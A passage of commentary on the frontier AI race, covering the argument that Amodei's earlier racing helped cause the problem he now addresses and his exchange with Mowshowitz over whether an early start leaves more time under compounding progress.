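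But that position works only if the companies can slow down when it matters, and an early start may have made this harder. A month before the call, Ngo argued that Amodei, by racing on OpenAI's behalf, had helped create the problem he was now trying to solve through Anthropic. When Amodei asked for restraint, the industry had several rich competitors and a lot of money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

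Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, returned in November to whether to work on AI at all. He answered partly that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so how they build it matters as well as whether they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even if Amodei is right about careful builders, that gives them a reason to join the field but not to make it advance sooner. The case for advancing sooner depends on the early start having left more time at the end, and under pure compounding it leaves no extra time.
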